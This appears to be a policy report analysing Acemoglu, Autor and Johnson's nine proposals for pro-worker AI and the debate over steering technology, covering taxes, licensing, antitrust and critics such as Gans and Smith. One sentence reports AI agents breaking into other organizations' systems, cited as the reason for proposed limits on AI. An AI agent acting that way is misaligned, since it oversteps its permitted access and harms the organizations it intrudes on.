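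Korinek and Stiglitz argue that as technology reduces the value of labor, the benefits of steering it first grow, but beyond a critical point they shrink and redistribution becomes the better policy. One possible reason is that higher wages add less when labor receives a small share of income. A 10 percent rise in wages is worth 6 percent of national income when labor receives 60 percent of that income, but only half a percent when labor receives 5 percent, at which point even a wasteful transfer could do more for workers. In that situation, they argue, steering should increasingly aim to improve people's well-being rather than their productivity at work.

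## The nine policy proposals

In about three pages, Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine ways for government to encourage pro-worker AI. They don't say which of their listed causes of underinvestment each proposal addresses, so the middle column of this table is this report's reconstruction.

| Proposal | Cause of underinvestment it bears on | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | buyers who prefer automation | Medicare, Medicaid, states, school districts |
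| AI expertise in government | none directly, but most of the others need it | federal and state governments |
| Research grants | a research culture that prizes AGI | federal research agencies |
| Prize competitions | the same, plus poor prospects for newcomers | federal research agencies and purchasers |
| Tax code | taxes that favor machines over workers | Congress |
| Antitrust | path dependence at the large AI companies | federal regulators and courts |
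| Worker voice | managers who want to depend less on workers | Congress, states, unions |
| Protection against "expertise theft" | the same | Congress and courts |
| Looser licensing | rules that keep workers from using new tools fully | state legislatures and licensing boards |

The paper doesn't estimate the cost of any of the nine proposals, and it isn't detailed enough to draft a law from. The Hamilton Project's recap of the launch lists six points from Johnson's policy talk but omits prizes and antitrust, so those two proposals may matter less to Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson.

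### Health care and education

Governments pay for much of health care and education, so they could create demand for pro-worker tools without first changing what private employers want. The United States spent $4.9 trillion on health care in 2023, 43 percent of it through government insurance programs, mainly Medicare and Medicaid. Public money covered 92 percent of spending on schools and 39 percent of spending on higher education. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI suits both sectors because teachers and medical staff adapt their work to each student or patient, and older technology did little to speed that up.

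Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call the public the "majority stakeholder" in both sectors, but its share in one of them is only 43 percent. The 92 percent figure for schools is also misleading, because most of that money comes from state and local taxes and around 13,000 school districts decide what to buy with it. A federal official therefore has much less influence over classrooms than the figure suggests.

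Their main precedent is the HITECH Act of 2009. Under this law the federal government paid hospitals and doctors to use electronic health records, and later cut Medicare payments to those that didn't. In less than a decade the share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10 percent to nearly all. The essay doesn't mention that the incentive payments came to more than $30 billion, that many hospitals ended up with systems that couldn't easily exchange records, or that doctors have complained ever since about the hours they spend typing, which is hardly the kind of new task the essay advocates.

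HITECH is good evidence that public money can spread a technology quickly, but not that officials can choose one that makes workers more valuable. Officials can check whether a hospital has electronic records much more easily than they can check whether a tool has made nurses' expertise more valuable.

Payment rules would still be a powerful tool. Suppose Medicare pays $100 for reading a scan, a radiologist's time costs $60 and the AI costs $10. If Medicare pays the same fee however the hospital reads the scan, the hospital keeps $90 by using AI alone and $30 by using AI and a radiologist. If Medicare pays only when a radiologist takes part, the hospital will use both. Such a rule protects an existing task without creating a new one. It also costs taxpayers an extra $60 whether or not the radiologist improves the diagnosis, because Medicare could have paid $40 for a reading by AI alone and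 left the hospital with the same $30.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a different payment rule, under which Medicare and Medicaid would set rates for care by nurse practitioners and other non-physicians who work with AI tools. This would probably widen access to care, but it counts as expertise-leveling in their own classification.

A school district's budget limits what its workers can gain. With a better tool, a district with $10 million for salaries can teach more, but it can raise average pay only if it employs fewer teachers or voters approve more money.

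In January 2026, Medicare began a six-state trial called WISeR, in which technology companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments and earn a share of the spending they prevent. The federal government told schools in July 2025 that they may spend existing grants on AI, including tutoring systems. Neither policy includes a test for the effect on workers' expertise.

### Experts who could tell the tools apart

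Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose a federal division of AI experts to advise other agencies. Experts would also work with schools, hospitals, patients and professional bodies to help set goals for AI in health care and education. They don't say where in government the division would sit, how large it would be or whether agencies would have to follow its advice.

They also give the experts no criterion to apply. Suppose two companies each offer a hospital a diagnostic tool for nurses. The hospital can test which tool lets nurses do more by running a trial and counting the cases they handle that they used to refer to a doctor. But it can't tell which tool makes nurses' expertise more valuable, because that depends on the whole market for nurses, which no single hospital can observe. A workable rule would probably have to rely on the trial, for instance by withholding part of the price until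 the trial shows that staff can handle cases they couldn't handle before.

Hiring the experts would be difficult too. Industry hired close to 70 percent of new US AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Acemoglu and colleagues mention this only as a problem for research grants, but a government office would compete for the same people. They also describe the field as "gripped by an ideological vision" of AGI, and they don't explain why its graduates would think differently once they worked for the government.

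Recent US policy has both cut and sought to expand the government's technical staff. In 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F, an in-house team that helped agencies build and buy software. That December it announced the US Tech Force, which was to bring about 1,000 technologists into government for two-year terms. Those terms would give them enough time to build a tool but little time to learn how it changes an occupation.

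### Grants and prizes

The federal government invested nearly $3 billion a year in AI research between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues call "surely enough money to move the needle". They want some of this funding to go to research on how AI can work with people without weakening their judgment or learning.

Whether $3 billion is enough depends on what it is for. The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure, so federal grants will hardly change what the leading models can do. Research on collaboration between people and AI is much cheaper. If 5 percent of the $3 billion went to field trials costing $2 million each, it would pay for 75 trials a year. Public funding also makes economic sense here because competitors can copy a good way of working with AI once it has been found. Of the nine proposals, this one probably has the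 best ratio of likely benefit to risk.

Federal research funding is less secure than it was. The government funded about a fifth of US research and development "until very recently", according to the paper. For 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, a major funder of academic computer science, by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut.

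When the government funds research directly, officials may back the wrong ideas and keep funding them. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore suggest prizes like those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which pays for results and lets competitors choose their methods. In China, they note, the government subsidizes many competing companies, most of which eventually fail. They doubt that so many publicly funded failures would be politically acceptable in the United States. Prizes reduce that problem because the losers have mostly spent their own money.

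DARPA's best-known prize is an awkward model for pro-worker technology. In 2004 it offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross a stretch of the Mojave Desert, and none finished. The following year five vehicles completed a similar course, and a team from Stanford won $2 million. The team's leader went on to start the Google project that became Waymo, which the paper cites as an example of automation that could put drivers out of work.

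The contest worked partly because anyone could see which car had crossed the desert. A prize for pro-worker AI would need an equally clear result. One possibility is to reward what a person and a tool achieve together beyond what either achieves alone. If *H* is the accuracy of people working alone, *A* the accuracy of AI alone and *C* their accuracy together, the score would be

*C* − max(*H*, *A*).

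If technicians reach 80 percent alone, the AI reaches 70 percent alone, and the two together reach 90 percent, the score is 10 points. If a better model reaches 95 percent alone and technicians add nothing to it, the score is zero. The judges would have to use the best AI available for *A*, since a developer could otherwise raise the score by making its own system perform worse alone. The score doesn't measure pay, but it would at least exclude tools that make their users unnecessary.

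Agencies would not need new powers for this. Congress gave them general authority to run prize competitions in 2010.

### The tax code

The tax proposal has the most research behind it. Acemoglu and colleagues write that the US tax code burdens companies much more for hiring people than for buying software to automate their work. They suggest a system in which the marginal taxes on the two are "equated", but in their two-page summary they ask only for "closer alignment".

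The evidence comes from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020). They compared effective tax rates, which account for deductions, on labor with those on equipment and software. For labor, they combined the 15.3 percent payroll tax with an average income tax of about 10 percent, then adjusted for health insurance and pensions, which are untaxed but which workers value at only about 65 cents per dollar. The result was 25.5 percent, or 33.5 percent including the public benefits that people lose when they take a job. The effective rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform.

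About half of the fall came from faster write-offs. A company normally deducts the cost of a machine from its taxable profit over several years. If it can deduct everything at once, it pays the same total tax but pays it later. For a $100,000 machine and a tax rate of 21 percent, an immediate write-off saves $21,000 this year. Five equal yearly deductions, starting this year, also save $21,000 in total, but at 5 percent interest these savings are worth only about $19,100 today.

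To find the best tax rates, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo built a model in which companies decide which tasks to automate. A tax does less damage when people change their behavior little in response, so the best rates depend on how strongly the supply of labor and capital each react to after-tax returns. They assumed that the two react about equally. They also assumed that wages are about 15 percent above what workers give up by taking a job, so employment is already too low, which is a reason to tax labor less than capital.

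| | Tax on capital | Tax on labor | Extra tax on automation | Change in employment | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System of the 2010s | 10% | 25.5% | none | – | 56.0% |
| Best tax rates | 26.7% | 18.2% | none | +4.0% | 56.8% |
| Automation tax only | 10% | 25.5% | 10.2% | +1.1% | 57.9% |
| Automation tax, lower capital tax | 8.4% | 25.5% | 12.9% | +1.6% | 58.4% |
| Automation tax, lower labor tax | 10% | 24.9% | 13.1% | +2.0% | 58.5% |

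Under the best rates, employment would be 4 percent higher. In an economy with 160 million workers, that is more than six million jobs, if none of the increase came as longer hours. The gain in people's well-being is much smaller, equivalent to 0.38 percent more consumption, because the additional workers give up time they also value. The best tax rate on labor is well below the best rate on capital, whereas the essay suggests that the two should be equal.

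Under an automation tax of about 10 percent, a company replaces a person only if the machine cuts costs by more than 10 percent. The tax would stop a self-checkout machine that saves 5 percent but not a robot that saves 40 percent. It creates fewer jobs than the best tax rates but raises the labor share more, because it discourages new automation without making machines more expensive in the tasks they already do. A reader who agrees with the essay about the value of human work might therefore prefer this tax, although the essay doesn't mention it.

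To tax automation, officials would have to identify it. The economist Lawrence Katz, commenting on the study, asked how they could tell which machines displace workers for little gain. A driverless truck might look like one of these machines but still create new markets for fresh food and more short-haul jobs. Another commentator, Eric Zwick, pointed out that consultants already help companies relabel parts of buildings as equipment to get faster write-offs. He expected an automation tax to promote "the full employment of accountants". Acemoglu accepted that the tax needed rethinking, but said it would still help to cut payroll taxes and reduce the favorable treatment of capital.

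The best tax rates also depend heavily on how much the supply of capital grows when investors' after-tax return rises by 1 percent, which is uncertain. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo used 0.65 percent, from studies of wealthy households in small European countries. Zwick cited estimates between 6 and 14 percent. Robert Hall suggested that if the supply were infinitely responsive, the best tax on capital would be about 10 percent, the same as in the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that the supply of capital to individual companies may be very responsive even if a whole country's savings are not, and Restrepo said that the gains survive higher values. These replies seem to support the direction of the result, but not the 4 percent figure.

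Olivier Blanchard had a more basic complaint. The study contains little direct evidence that taxes change how much companies automate.

Some evidence of this kind suggests the opposite. In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) used census data on US manufacturing plants to study tax policies that made capital cheaper. Plants that benefited more invested more and employed more people, though wages and productivity didn't grow. According to the paper's 2022 version, demand rose most for production workers, who operate the machines. The plants increased their output, which seems to have required both more capital and more workers.

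This is a problem for the claim that cheap capital reduces employment, at least in factories. It doesn't refute the claim for the whole economy, because a plant that expands with a tax advantage may take orders from one without one. Zwick also cites a study by Tuzel and Zhang in which companies that bought more equipment in response to tax breaks employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Machine tools need operators and AI agents may not, so the factory results may not apply to AI.

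Other critics reject the whole approach. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, argued that higher taxes on machinery would significantly slow wage growth. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* uses the example of self-checkout machines to object that the argument leaves out what cashiers can do once they are freed from the checkout. That objection is fair if cashiers find other work easily, but the 2020 study assumes that the labor market does not work that well.

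### What Congress did instead

Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* singled out a cut in immediate write-offs as a possible fix. In 2025 Congress instead made them permanent through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which lets companies write off 100 percent of the cost of equipment and software at once. Under the previous law, the share would have been 40 percent in 2025, 20 percent in 2026 and zero in 2027. The 100 percent write-off applies to property that companies acquired after January 19, 2025, according to IRS guidance (2026), and Tax Foundation lists computer software among the assets that qualify.

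Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates what this did to taxes on new corporate investment:

| | Before the 2025 law | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Ready-made software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |
| Training in skills specific to the company | 1.9% | 1.8% |

A negative rate is a subsidy. The method differs from the 2020 study's, so the levels aren't directly comparable, but the gap between the tax rates on labor and software has clearly widened. The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* estimates that the rate on new investment fell by an average of 6 percentage points for corporations and 8 for businesses whose owners pay the tax themselves. The essay came out seven months after the law passed, but it relies on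 the 2020 study to describe the "current" tax code and doesn't mention the change, which would have strengthened its case.

The last row of the table weakens part of that case. Acemoglu and colleagues want the tax code to treat worker training and software purchases equally, but employers can already immediately deduct the cost of training they pay for. Before 2025, the tax code heavily favored such training over ready-made software, and now it treats them the same. The remaining bias is against the worker, who pays income and payroll tax on any raise the training brings.

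The drop in tax rates probably has only a modest effect on investment, even though it looks enormous. These rates measure tax as a share of an investment's return, which is much smaller than its price. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the law cut the cost of using capital by 2.3 percent and would raise investment by about 1.4 percent. Repealing it would presumably lower investment by a similarly small amount. Most of the extra employment in the 2020 study probably comes from lower taxes on labor, which the government would have to pay for somehow.

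AI also differs from the machines in the study in that many companies rent it. A subscription to an AI service is an ordinary business expense, which a company could always deduct in the year it paid. Slower write-offs would affect subscribers only indirectly, by making data centers more expensive for the companies that own them.

Equal taxation would help pro-worker tools in one respect, by making a worker with a tool cheaper relative to a machine that replaces the worker. Suppose a company can do a job with a machine that costs 100, or with a worker who costs 85 and a tool that costs 15. If a reform makes capital 5 percent more expensive and labor 5 percent cheaper, the machine will cost 105 and the worker with the tool will cost 96.50. The tool also becomes more expensive, but the worker accounts for most of the combined cost. Unlike the health care and grant proposals, equal taxation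 does not require officials to decide which software is pro-worker.

In 2026 some members of Congress proposed taxing AI directly, mainly to raise money. Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announced a bill against mass unemployment caused by AI. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), the bill would put an excise tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and spend the revenue on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. A token tax applies to an AI tool that assists an electrician as well as to an agent that replaces a clerk, though an agent that works alone for hours probably uses far more tokens.

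Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes another bill, from September, that would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a trust fund for workers. Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes one supporter, the former White House official Bharat Ramamurti, who thinks the bill would push AI adoption "in a pro-worker direction". But it seems mainly intended to pay for training and support after jobs change. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reported in October that lawmakers were also considering longer unemployment benefits. These measures would do little to change which tools companies build.

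### Antitrust

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a few dominant companies spread their business models through the industry because start-ups build what these companies will buy. They want stricter review of mergers and action against predatory pricing, where a company sells below cost to drive out competitors, which might leave more room for companies with other ideas.

"Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence" offers no evidence that the new companies would choose pro-worker tools. If customers want automation, more competition among developers will make it cheaper. In the earlier example, a worker earns 30 and would produce 20 elsewhere. If a dominant developer charges 35 for a machine that costs 25 to make, the employer keeps the worker. If competition brings the price down to 25, the employer buys the machine, which leaves society 5 worse off. Antitrust enforcement may well be good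 policy for other reasons, but it could either help or hurt workers.

Antitrust law has also proved difficult to apply to acquisitions of start-ups. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the government's attempt to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Large companies can also acquire a start-up's staff and technology without a merger, as Microsoft did in 2024 when it hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and licensed its models. Stricter merger review would have to cover deals like Microsoft's to have much effect on AI.

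### Worker voice

Acemoglu and colleagues want institutions that give workers a say. Managers who want to depend less on their workers have little reason to ask them which tools to buy. The paper mentions unions and other civil society groups that could speak for workers, but its only concrete example is updating health and safety rules to limit untested AI and intrusive surveillance.

Others have been more specific. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, written with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation and two other groups, proposes stronger bargaining rights to balance employers' power. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, from November 2026, examines two industry-wide institutions. In sectoral bargaining, unions and employers negotiate one agreement for an industry. An industry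 standards board, usually with members from both sides, sets or recommends minimum conditions. California has had such a board for fast food since 2024.

An industry-wide rule solves a problem that bargaining at one company can't. Suppose a warehouse agrees not to use cameras to speed up its staff, and its costs are 5 percent higher than those of a competitor that uses them. The warehouse will lose customers, and its workers may lose their jobs. If the rule binds both companies, neither can gain an advantage by using cameras this way, though customers pay somewhat more.

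Worker voice, however, gives influence to people who already have jobs in the industry. They have good reasons to oppose surveillance, and they often know better than developers which part of a job a tool could improve. They have less reason to welcome a tool that lets newcomers do their work or creates jobs for other people. Worker voice is therefore likely to be better at blocking harmful uses of AI than at finding new tasks.

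Few American workers have such a voice. Only about 6 percent of private-sector employees belong to a union, and US law mostly organizes bargaining company by company. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. The Teamsters union backs Kelly's bill partly because it would put working people "at the table".

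### Expertise theft

"Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence" proposes a legal framework to give workers more control over two practices. AI developers train models on books, articles, pictures and other published work without paying the people who made them. Employers train AI on records of how their own staff work, and the staff may be teaching their replacement. The paper doesn't specify what rights the framework would contain.

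Copyright law already covers published work, and US courts have begun to apply it to AI training. The main question is whether training counts as fair use, which needs no permission. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research tool on material from its competitor Westlaw. Ross appealed. In June 2025 a judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another California judge ruled for Meta because the writers who sued had shown too little harm to the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases.

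These rulings differ on whether creators can object to a machine that competes with them, the issue most relevant to the essay. The Delaware judge gave competition a lot of weight, and the judge in the Meta case thought it could be decisive with better evidence. Anthropic's settlement pays authors for pirated copies, not for competition from the model. The essay discusses none of these cases. It compares the situation to the music piracy of the Napster years, which fits the pirated library better than a model trained on books the developer bought.

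Copyright does little to protect the second group. An electrician's way of finding a fault isn't a published work, and what employees write on the job normally belongs to the employer. Union contracts come closest to protecting them. After the 2023 strikes, Hollywood actors won the right to consent and payment when studios make digital copies of them. Writers won limits on how studios use AI in scripts, but their contract didn't settle whether AI can be trained on their work.

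A right held by each worker separately might be worth very little. Suppose a company has 100 technicians, and each would lose $5,000 if the company automated their work. The company would gain $300,000, and it needs records from any 20 of them to train the system. Together the technicians would lose $500,000, so if they decided as a group, they would refuse any price the company could afford. But a technician who expects 20 colleagues to agree expects to lose the $5,000 anyway, and may as well accept $100. The company could then get its records for $2,000. Only a collective right, such as a union's power to refuse for everybody, would give the technicians real control.

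Stronger rights could also obstruct the tools that the paper recommends. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians depends on a database of faults that experienced workers documented. If each worker could withdraw their contributions, the assistant would become less useful or more expensive. A better rule might let employers use such records to advise workers but require a negotiated payment before the records are used to replace anyone. Because the same database could serve both purposes, somebody would have to monitor how the company used it.

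### Looser licensing

Roughly one in five American workers needs an occupational license, and the rules often reserve tasks for a particular profession. AI might enable a nurse practitioner to diagnose more illnesses or a paralegal to prepare more legal documents, but it has little value if the law forbids them to do so. Acemoglu and colleagues ask policymakers to watch for established professions that block other workers from taking on these tasks. They cite research that generally finds licensing reduces competition and raises prices, with mixed effects on quality at best.

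States set most licensing rules. More than half already let nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision, and Medicare usually pays them 85 percent of a doctor's rate. The American Medical Association has for decades opposed giving nurse practitioners wider powers. Its opposition is also a kind of worker voice, so the essay proposes overruling one workers' organization while strengthening others. It gives no principle for deciding whose voice should count, though doctors are not the workers most people worry about when they think of AI.

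This proposal also fits poorly with the paper's theory. A nurse practitioner who uses AI to take over a doctor's tasks is a clear case of expertise-leveling, which Acemoglu and colleagues rate as ambiguous for workers. They admit that AI tools will create conflict between workers with different expertise, but still treat the barriers as the problem. The most natural defense is that nurse practitioners earn less than doctors and patients would pay less. Both are good reasons, but they concern fairness and price, which are not part of the paper's definition of pro-worker technology.

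Looser licensing could even reduce excessive automation. Suppose a license is why the worker in the earlier example earns 30 instead of 20. If new competitors bring her pay down to 22, her employer no longer has a reason to buy the machine that costs 25. She keeps her job because her expertise has lost some of its market value, and pro-worker technology is supposed to prevent that loss.

Licensing also protects workers from automation. If only a licensed person may prescribe drugs or represent a client, software can't legally do either alone, however good it is. A state could let nurse practitioners do more while still requiring a licensed person for each decision, or it could drop that requirement altogether, which would expose both doctors and nurse practitioners to automation. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson don't distinguish between these two reforms.

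## Steering technology compared with other remedies

To get more pro-worker AI, a government has to change what companies invent, or at least how they use AI, and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson believe it can. Some critics would rather let companies experiment and correct the results, while others would strengthen workers' bargaining position or tax the gains from automation and share them out.

### Redirecting innovation: the case of cars

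Acemoglu has argued for about 30 years that inventors respond to prices and regulations, so the direction of technology is partly a choice. Gans, one of his critics, does not dispute this. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, he finds it compelling that companies in countries where workers have more power chose different technologies and, as far as anyone can tell, still compete globally.

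In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson point to renewable energy as a precedent for redirecting AI. Some of the best measurements of how innovation changes direction come from the car industry. In a 2016 study, Philippe Aghion and four other economists examined how the industry's patenting responded to fuel prices, which differ between countries largely because of taxes. Each company sells in a different mix of countries, so each faces a different average price. When that price was 10 percent higher, companies filed about 10 percent more patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles and about 6 percent fewer for combustion engines.

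A company that files 20 clean patents and 100 dirty ones a year would therefore move to 22 and 94. This raises the clean share from 17 to 19 percent, a real but slow change of direction. Companies with many combustion patents also tended to keep adding to them, and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suspect similar path dependence in the AI industry.

Governments seem to be better at changing which inventions are profitable than at ordering a particular invention. Officials can set a fuel tax without knowing whether batteries or hydrogen will prove better. In 2007, Congress went further and ordered fuel suppliers to use 16 billion gallons of fuel made from grasses, wood and waste by 2022. Nobody found a cheap way to make that much, and regulators cut the 2022 requirement to about 0.6 billion gallons.

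The proposal to tax labor and machines more equally is the nearest equivalent to a fuel tax for AI, but it would be less precise. A fuel tax can target the harm directly because a gallon of gasoline releases the same amount of carbon whoever burns it. AI's effect on wages is harder to target because the same software can raise one worker's pay and lower another's, and no instrument measures either effect.

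In a 2026 paper with Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott, Acemoglu and Autor present newer evidence that technology responds to the labor market. They find more labor-saving patents in countries and regions with lower birth rates, and faster wage growth in US areas with lower birth rates. They attribute this to businesses automating where young workers are scarce. If they are right, pro-worker policy partly undermines itself, because anything that makes workers more expensive, including a policy that makes their expertise more valuable, gives developers another reason to replace them.

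The economics blogger Noah Smith doubts the result. He points out that the link between birth rates and growth across countries loses statistical significance once the economists control for education, urbanization and other differences. Within the United States, talented people may simply have moved to cities like Boston and San Francisco, which also had low birth rates in 1940.

Smith also sees a contradiction, because automation raises wages in the new paper but lowers them in Acemoglu's work on robots and AI. The conflict is probably less sharp than he suggests. A machine doesn't displace anyone if it does a job that nobody is available to do, and in Acemoglu's own model automation can raise average pay while hurting the workers it replaces. Still, the new paper makes it harder to treat automation as bad for workers in general.

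### Who should choose the direction

Acemoglu wants democratic institutions to decide the direction of AI development. Kasy (2022), in *Democratic control of the means of prediction*, breaks Acemoglu's argument into three steps: technical progress creates winners and losers, its direction depends on social decisions, and only democratic control can ensure that these decisions benefit most people. Kasy agrees and adds that democratic control should extend to the data AI systems learn from and the goals developers give them.

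Acemoglu made the case again in the exchange on Twitter that Gans collected in October 2026. He wrote that people keep hearing both that AI will transform jobs, science and politics and that they should leave it to experts, which he finds hard to reconcile in a democracy. He listed the arguments for leaving it to experts: polarization has damaged democratic decision-making, most citizens don't understand AI well enough, competition already disciplines the developers, and today's AI leaders are ethical enough to trust. He found many of these unconvincing. On polarization, he replied that big challenges sometimes bring societies together.

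Gans partly agrees. He writes that somebody always chooses what a machine learning system should aim for, so the people in AI labs impose their choices on everyone else. He mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for its AI without any public convention.

This is a good reason to give voters a say, but they might not choose pro-worker AI. Voters are also consumers, and they may prefer cheaper services to better-paid technicians. In 2025, for example, Congress made automation cheaper through an ordinary democratic decision when it made immediate tax write-offs for equipment and software permanent.

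Acemoglu doesn't expect any single law to be enough. In a paper described in IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026), he writes that the most important tool "is not a silver bullet policy" and calls for a change of perspective. He also wants governments to create corporate demand for pro-worker tools and to pay for demonstrations that they work, which would give skeptics something to check.

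### Deciding in advance or correcting later

Acemoglu proposes confining AI to safe domains in response to AI agents that break into other organizations' systems. Gans objects that such "walls" would discourage experimentation and leave the rest to a few people. He thinks most of today's uses of AI would not exist if governments or the industry had started with such limits. He would deal with problems as they appear, and he is optimistic because societies have learned to manage people "with all their distortions".

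He was writing about safety, but his argument also bears on pro-worker policy. Suppose a new tool is equally likely to raise or lower workers' total pay by $10 million a year for ten years, and nobody can tell in advance which it will do. If the government bans the tool, workers gain nothing. Allowing it, and withdrawing it after two years if it lowers pay, gives workers an expected gain of $40 million (half of $100 million minus half of $20 million).

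That calculation assumes that withdrawing the tool ends the losses. If they continue for the full ten years anyway, the expected gain is zero, and if lost jobs also lead to illness and broken families, the ban would have been better. Correcting harm later therefore works better for a bad scheduling program than for the collapse of an occupation, because people who leave a trade rarely return.

The writer Evgeny Morozov goes further than Gans. According to The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, he argues that people will discover what AI is for only through open-ended experiments, so society can't guide it by purposes agreed on beforehand. The disagreement among economic forecasts gives his view some support. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade range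 from 0.1 to 30 percentage points.

But this is an argument against blocking tools, and most of the essay's nine proposals wouldn't block any. A grant for a field trial or a prize for a new tool leads to more experiments. If the tool fails, the public loses the money and companies carry on as before. Limits on surveillance are the clearest exception, but people already know a good deal about the harm surveillance does.

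Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, want to change the direction of AI through research and the market. They propose "white-box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that a person can step in. They imagine a world without open-source software, where developers had trained coding agents to produce finished programs that no human can read. They think such agents would have replaced programmers, whereas agents that write readable code help programmers.

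This is a more concrete goal than raising the value of expertise, because a buyer can check whether a tool shows its work. It should also help experts notice when the tool is wrong, which is when their judgment matters. To build such agents, developers need records of how lawyers or doctors get from a problem to a solution. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are collecting these records mostly for automation. Readable code also hasn't protected all workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that jobs for young workers had declined in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development.

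### "We Must Act Now" and Smith's refusal to sign

Steering AI gained a lot of public support in the summer of 2026. On July 13, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a statement, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized it.

In a text of only a few sentences, the signatories warn that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They mention large-scale job losses as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects and build the institutions needed to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society", but they don't propose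 any particular policy.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson all seem to have signed the statement. MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that the center's co-directors signed, and the three hold those positions. Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* names Acemoglu and Johnson among the signatories, along with OpenAI's finance chief, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that nearly 2,000 people had signed two days after the release, ranging from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right.

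Executives of the leading AI companies and some of their best-known critics could all sign the text because it doesn't commit anyone to much. Even the organizers emphasized different things. Brynjolfsson wanted AI to complement people and not just imitate them. Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, compared the situation to driving in fog and called for an effort to clarify it.

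Smith declined a friend's request to sign. On his blog, Noahpinion, he explains that the organizers might later add policies, and that people would associate him with them whether or not he supported them. He also thinks steering, the one hint of a policy, is a bad idea. He quotes Acemoglu, who wrote that he could not sign the first version and had "a hand in revising it". Smith guesses that Acemoglu added the part about steering, but it could have been there from the start, since Brynjolfsson has argued for years that AI should augment people.

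Smith mainly objects that nobody can foresee whether a technology will replace workers or help them. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power in 1765. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, expected it to make radiologists unnecessary within a few years, but their hiring and pay boomed instead. Smith argues that a panel of experts who tried to pick worker-friendly inventions would hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random. He also distrusts Acemoglu's record, because he thinks most later studies contradict Acemoglu's finding that companies that buy robots hire fewer people.

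He also objects that there may be nothing to fix. Employment rates for young adults and for recent college graduates are about what they were before ChatGPT, and one recent study found that companies that adopt AI hire more people than others in their industry. He suggests that AI may already complement workers well, in which case any large intervention would make things worse.

Smith's point about foresight is a strong objection to having officials choose between lines of basic research, but a weaker one to policies for existing tools. Buyers can test those tools in trials, and changing the tax treatment of labor doesn't require a forecast about any tool. The example of radiologists doesn't clearly support Smith either, because Acemoglu and Johnson used it in *Power and Progress* to show how much expert work machines can't do.

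Smith's evidence on jobs is relevant to the claim that people must act now, but less relevant to the value of expertise. Employment can stay the same while workers move into jobs that pay less for what they know. It's also hard to argue both that nobody can predict how AI will affect workers and that the present course is probably close to the best one, though Smith says only that it "might be".

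### *The Economist* against Acemoglu

On August 17, *The Economist* published an article whose headline called Acemoglu "the world's most influential economist" and "oddly unconvincing". It criticized his research on political institutions and his views on AI. The article mentions Smith as a critic, and Smith quotes an anonymous economist in it who complains that Acemoglu's models "inform populist policies that have been tried before and failed". Acemoglu said the article felt like a "hit piece", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*, and sent the magazine a reply.

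Smith thinks most of the article's criticisms are justified but don't discredit Acemoglu, because almost any leading economist's work has similar weaknesses. The anonymous remark doesn't describe the essay's nine proposals very well. *The Economist* itself might support looser licensing and lower taxes on labor.

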